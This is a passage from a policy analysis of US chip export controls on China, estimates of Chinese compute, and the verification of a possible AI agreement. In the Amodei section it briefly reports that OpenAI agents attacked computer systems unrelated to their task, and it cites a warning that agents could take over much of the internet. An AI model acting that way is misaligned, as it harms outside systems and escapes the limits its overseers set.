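Congress is close to passing three more controls as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include them. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, as they have with its predecessors for half a century.

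| Bill | What it would do | Most relevant part of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access | Legal imports and rented chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggled chips |
| Match Act | Press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment, then extend American controls to foreign companies | Chinese-made chips |

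The case for a Blackwell ban hardly depends on how much compute China has. A million B200s would add about 2.5 million H100e, more than doubling the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. They would nearly double the total even if smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range. The case for the Match Act depends more on forecasts of Chinese production than on how much compute China has now. The case for the Chip Security Act depends most on the current count, because the act's benefit depends on how many chips are smuggled.

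The politics of chip export controls have shifted over the year. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, over the objections of the White House adviser David Sacks (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). As introduced, the bill gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). By November the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed any of the three bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The latest push followed scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and was not prompted by a new estimate of China's compute.

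Businesses would bear real costs. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned equipment makers from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with American permission. Townhall also warns that extra licensing could drive customers in other countries towards Chinese chips. That risk is hard to judge, but it would grow if Huawei had chips to spare for export.

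### How far democracies can slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then with authoritarian governments.

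The second step involves China. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the American lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If American companies slow down more than that, Chinese companies that haven't slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and supports tighter controls on chips, equipment, remote access and distillation.

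The Anthropic co-founder cares about the size of the lead because he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But by his own numbers, Chinese models trail by only about seven months, so the rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make room for negotiations. But he warned that a group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, so those negotiations may come too late.

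ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. Suppose that following American companies closely, through distillation and other means, is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. On the Institute for Progress's scale, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, so halving American companies' compute would shorten their lead by about three months.

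The same scale converts the uncertainty about China's compute into months of progress. If smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range instead of the bottom, Chinese companies would have about 1.5 times as much compute, equivalent to about two months of progress. The difference between the ends of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 and 4.8 million H100e, is equivalent to between four and five months. These estimates assume that the leading developers get a proportional share of the extra chips, which is doubtful for smuggled chips spread over many buyers. Still, four or five months is a large part of a seven-month lead.

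Testers can measure how far Chinese models currently lag by comparing models directly, without a chip count. The count matters for forecasting how fast Chinese developers could advance on their own, and for judging whether one of them could be secretly training a much better model.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, replied to Amodei in December 2026 that a larger lead may never feel large enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough.

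She argues that fear of China persists whatever the measured gap, because when tests show Chinese models months behind, people shift their concern to China's talent, data or electricity, often on weak evidence. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though news stories about researchers returning to China suggest a brain drain. China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so American and Chinese developers start by training on largely the same Western text.

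President Trump's response to Amodei fits her account. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposed slowing down even though he said the United States was ahead, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

Qian's evidence about motives comes partly from conversations, and it doesn't refute Amodei's reasoning. A country that slows down by more than its lead can still lose the lead, however irrational its other fears are. Her stronger point is that a policy of getting ahead first has no end unless someone says in advance how large a lead is enough. Better data on China's compute would help only after that decision. Officials who want the largest lead possible would act the same whatever the estimate, but if they had agreed that nine months was enough, for example, a four-month error in the forecast would matter a great deal.

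### Why an agreement needs better numbers

Kumari reports that Amodei thinks an agreement with China must either come with strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. The narrow options include a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, neither of which requires counting anyone's chips. The more ambitious options include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves and on the overall pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

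Compute is an obvious thing to limit, because chips are physical objects and large clusters use a lot of power. But a limit requires countries to declare how much they have. If inspectors find 50,000 chips in a warehouse in Guizhou, they can't tell whether the chips break the agreement unless China has already listed what it has and where. The other side also needs to check that list against sources China doesn't control, such as sales records, satellite images or other countries' customs data.

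Present estimates are far too rough for this. Epoch AI's smuggling range spans 1.3 million H100e. By the earlier calculation, a training run ten times as large as the one for OpenAI's o1 would take about 130,000 H100s for 90 days. The uncertainty about smuggling alone could therefore hide ten such runs at once, even though it can't change the ranking of the two countries.

The form of the limit also affects what each side would want to declare. Under a fixed cap, a country gains by declaring too few chips. If each side must instead halve its stock, a country gains by declaring too many, since one that has 3 million H100e and declares 4 million can keep 2 million and give up only a third of what it has. Negotiators would also have to decide which country must declare the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, since the host country, the owner's country and China could all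 reasonably leave them out.

The terms of an agreement could be as hard to settle as its verification. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use threats to get a mutual agreement. If Epoch AI's shares are right, a freeze at present levels would leave China with about a seventh of the American total. Equal limits would require the United States either to give up most of its chips or to let China catch up.

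In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up work on technology that lets countries that distrust each other check each other's compliance with an agreement. Starting early makes sense even if no agreement is in sight, because a verification system would take time to build and test.

### Where better data could come from

Most of the uncertainty is in two of the four parts of ChinaTalk's count:

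| Part of China's compute | Width of the 90 percent range (H100e) | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.2 million | Customer checks by cloud companies |
| Smuggled | 1.15 million | Chip tracking, customs comparisons, intelligence |
| Chinese-made | 540,000 | Company accounts, satellite images, intelligence |
| Legally imported | 175,000 | Sellers' accounts |

Rented and smuggled chips account for about three quarters of the combined width of the uncertainty ranges. Both usually pass through companies outside mainland China, so the United States could learn much more about them without China's cooperation.

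Requiring cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are, as banks do, would probably help most. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024. ChinaTalk supports this kind of rule and some way to make Nvidia tell the government who uses its chips at smaller cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The licensing rule of November 2026 will produce some of this information, but only for data centres that need a licence. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself where it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

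ChinaTalk accepts that such checks could invade customers' privacy and expose cloud companies to legal liability, and asks lawyers to look for ways around both problems. These risks depend largely on what companies have to report. For a national count, a cloud company would need to report only how many chips it rents to customers from each country, not their names or any details of their work. Enforcing the export controls requires names. Even with names, a Chinese company could rent through a middleman, so the count of chips used by Chinese companies would still be too low.

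Mandatory reporting by chip owners would work well for companies within reach of American law, and the Chip Security Act would automate part of it. Nvidia and other companies had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that in December Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. That weakens the objection, at least for customers who cooperate. A smuggler could presumably disconnect the chips, although a cluster that suddenly stopped reporting would be worth investigating. Tracking won't find chips that reached China years ago, or any that Huawei made.

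For those, the United States would have to rely on intelligence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill that would require a government report on China's AI. PolicySoup's *H.R. 6275 (119th) Bill Overview* describes an annual public report for three years, with a classified annex if needed, covering China's compute capacity, diverted chips and whether the controls work. In August, Senators Husted and Warner introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026). This is the cheapest proposal and puts no burden on companies. But government estimates aren't necessarily good. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. The report would be much more useful if it included its assumptions and ranges along with the total.

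### China's reasons for keeping quiet

Chinese owners have little reason to disclose the missing figures. Sugon's public statements helped get it blacklisted, and a company that declared smuggled chips would expose its suppliers. A precise national figure could also hurt Beijing, because a low one would be a sign that the export controls are working and a high one would help those who want to tighten them. This explanation is inferred from incentives, but Chinese distrust is documented. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

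The United States is also limited in how much it can pressure China, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that this has made Washington careful about harsher measures.

The United States would also have to decide what to do with anything China disclosed. If American officials use a list of chips to find smugglers and blacklist their customers, Chinese companies will leave smuggled chips off the next list. An agreement that depended on honest totals would probably have to exempt all declared chips from penalties, even smuggled ones, which supporters of the export controls would find very hard to accept.
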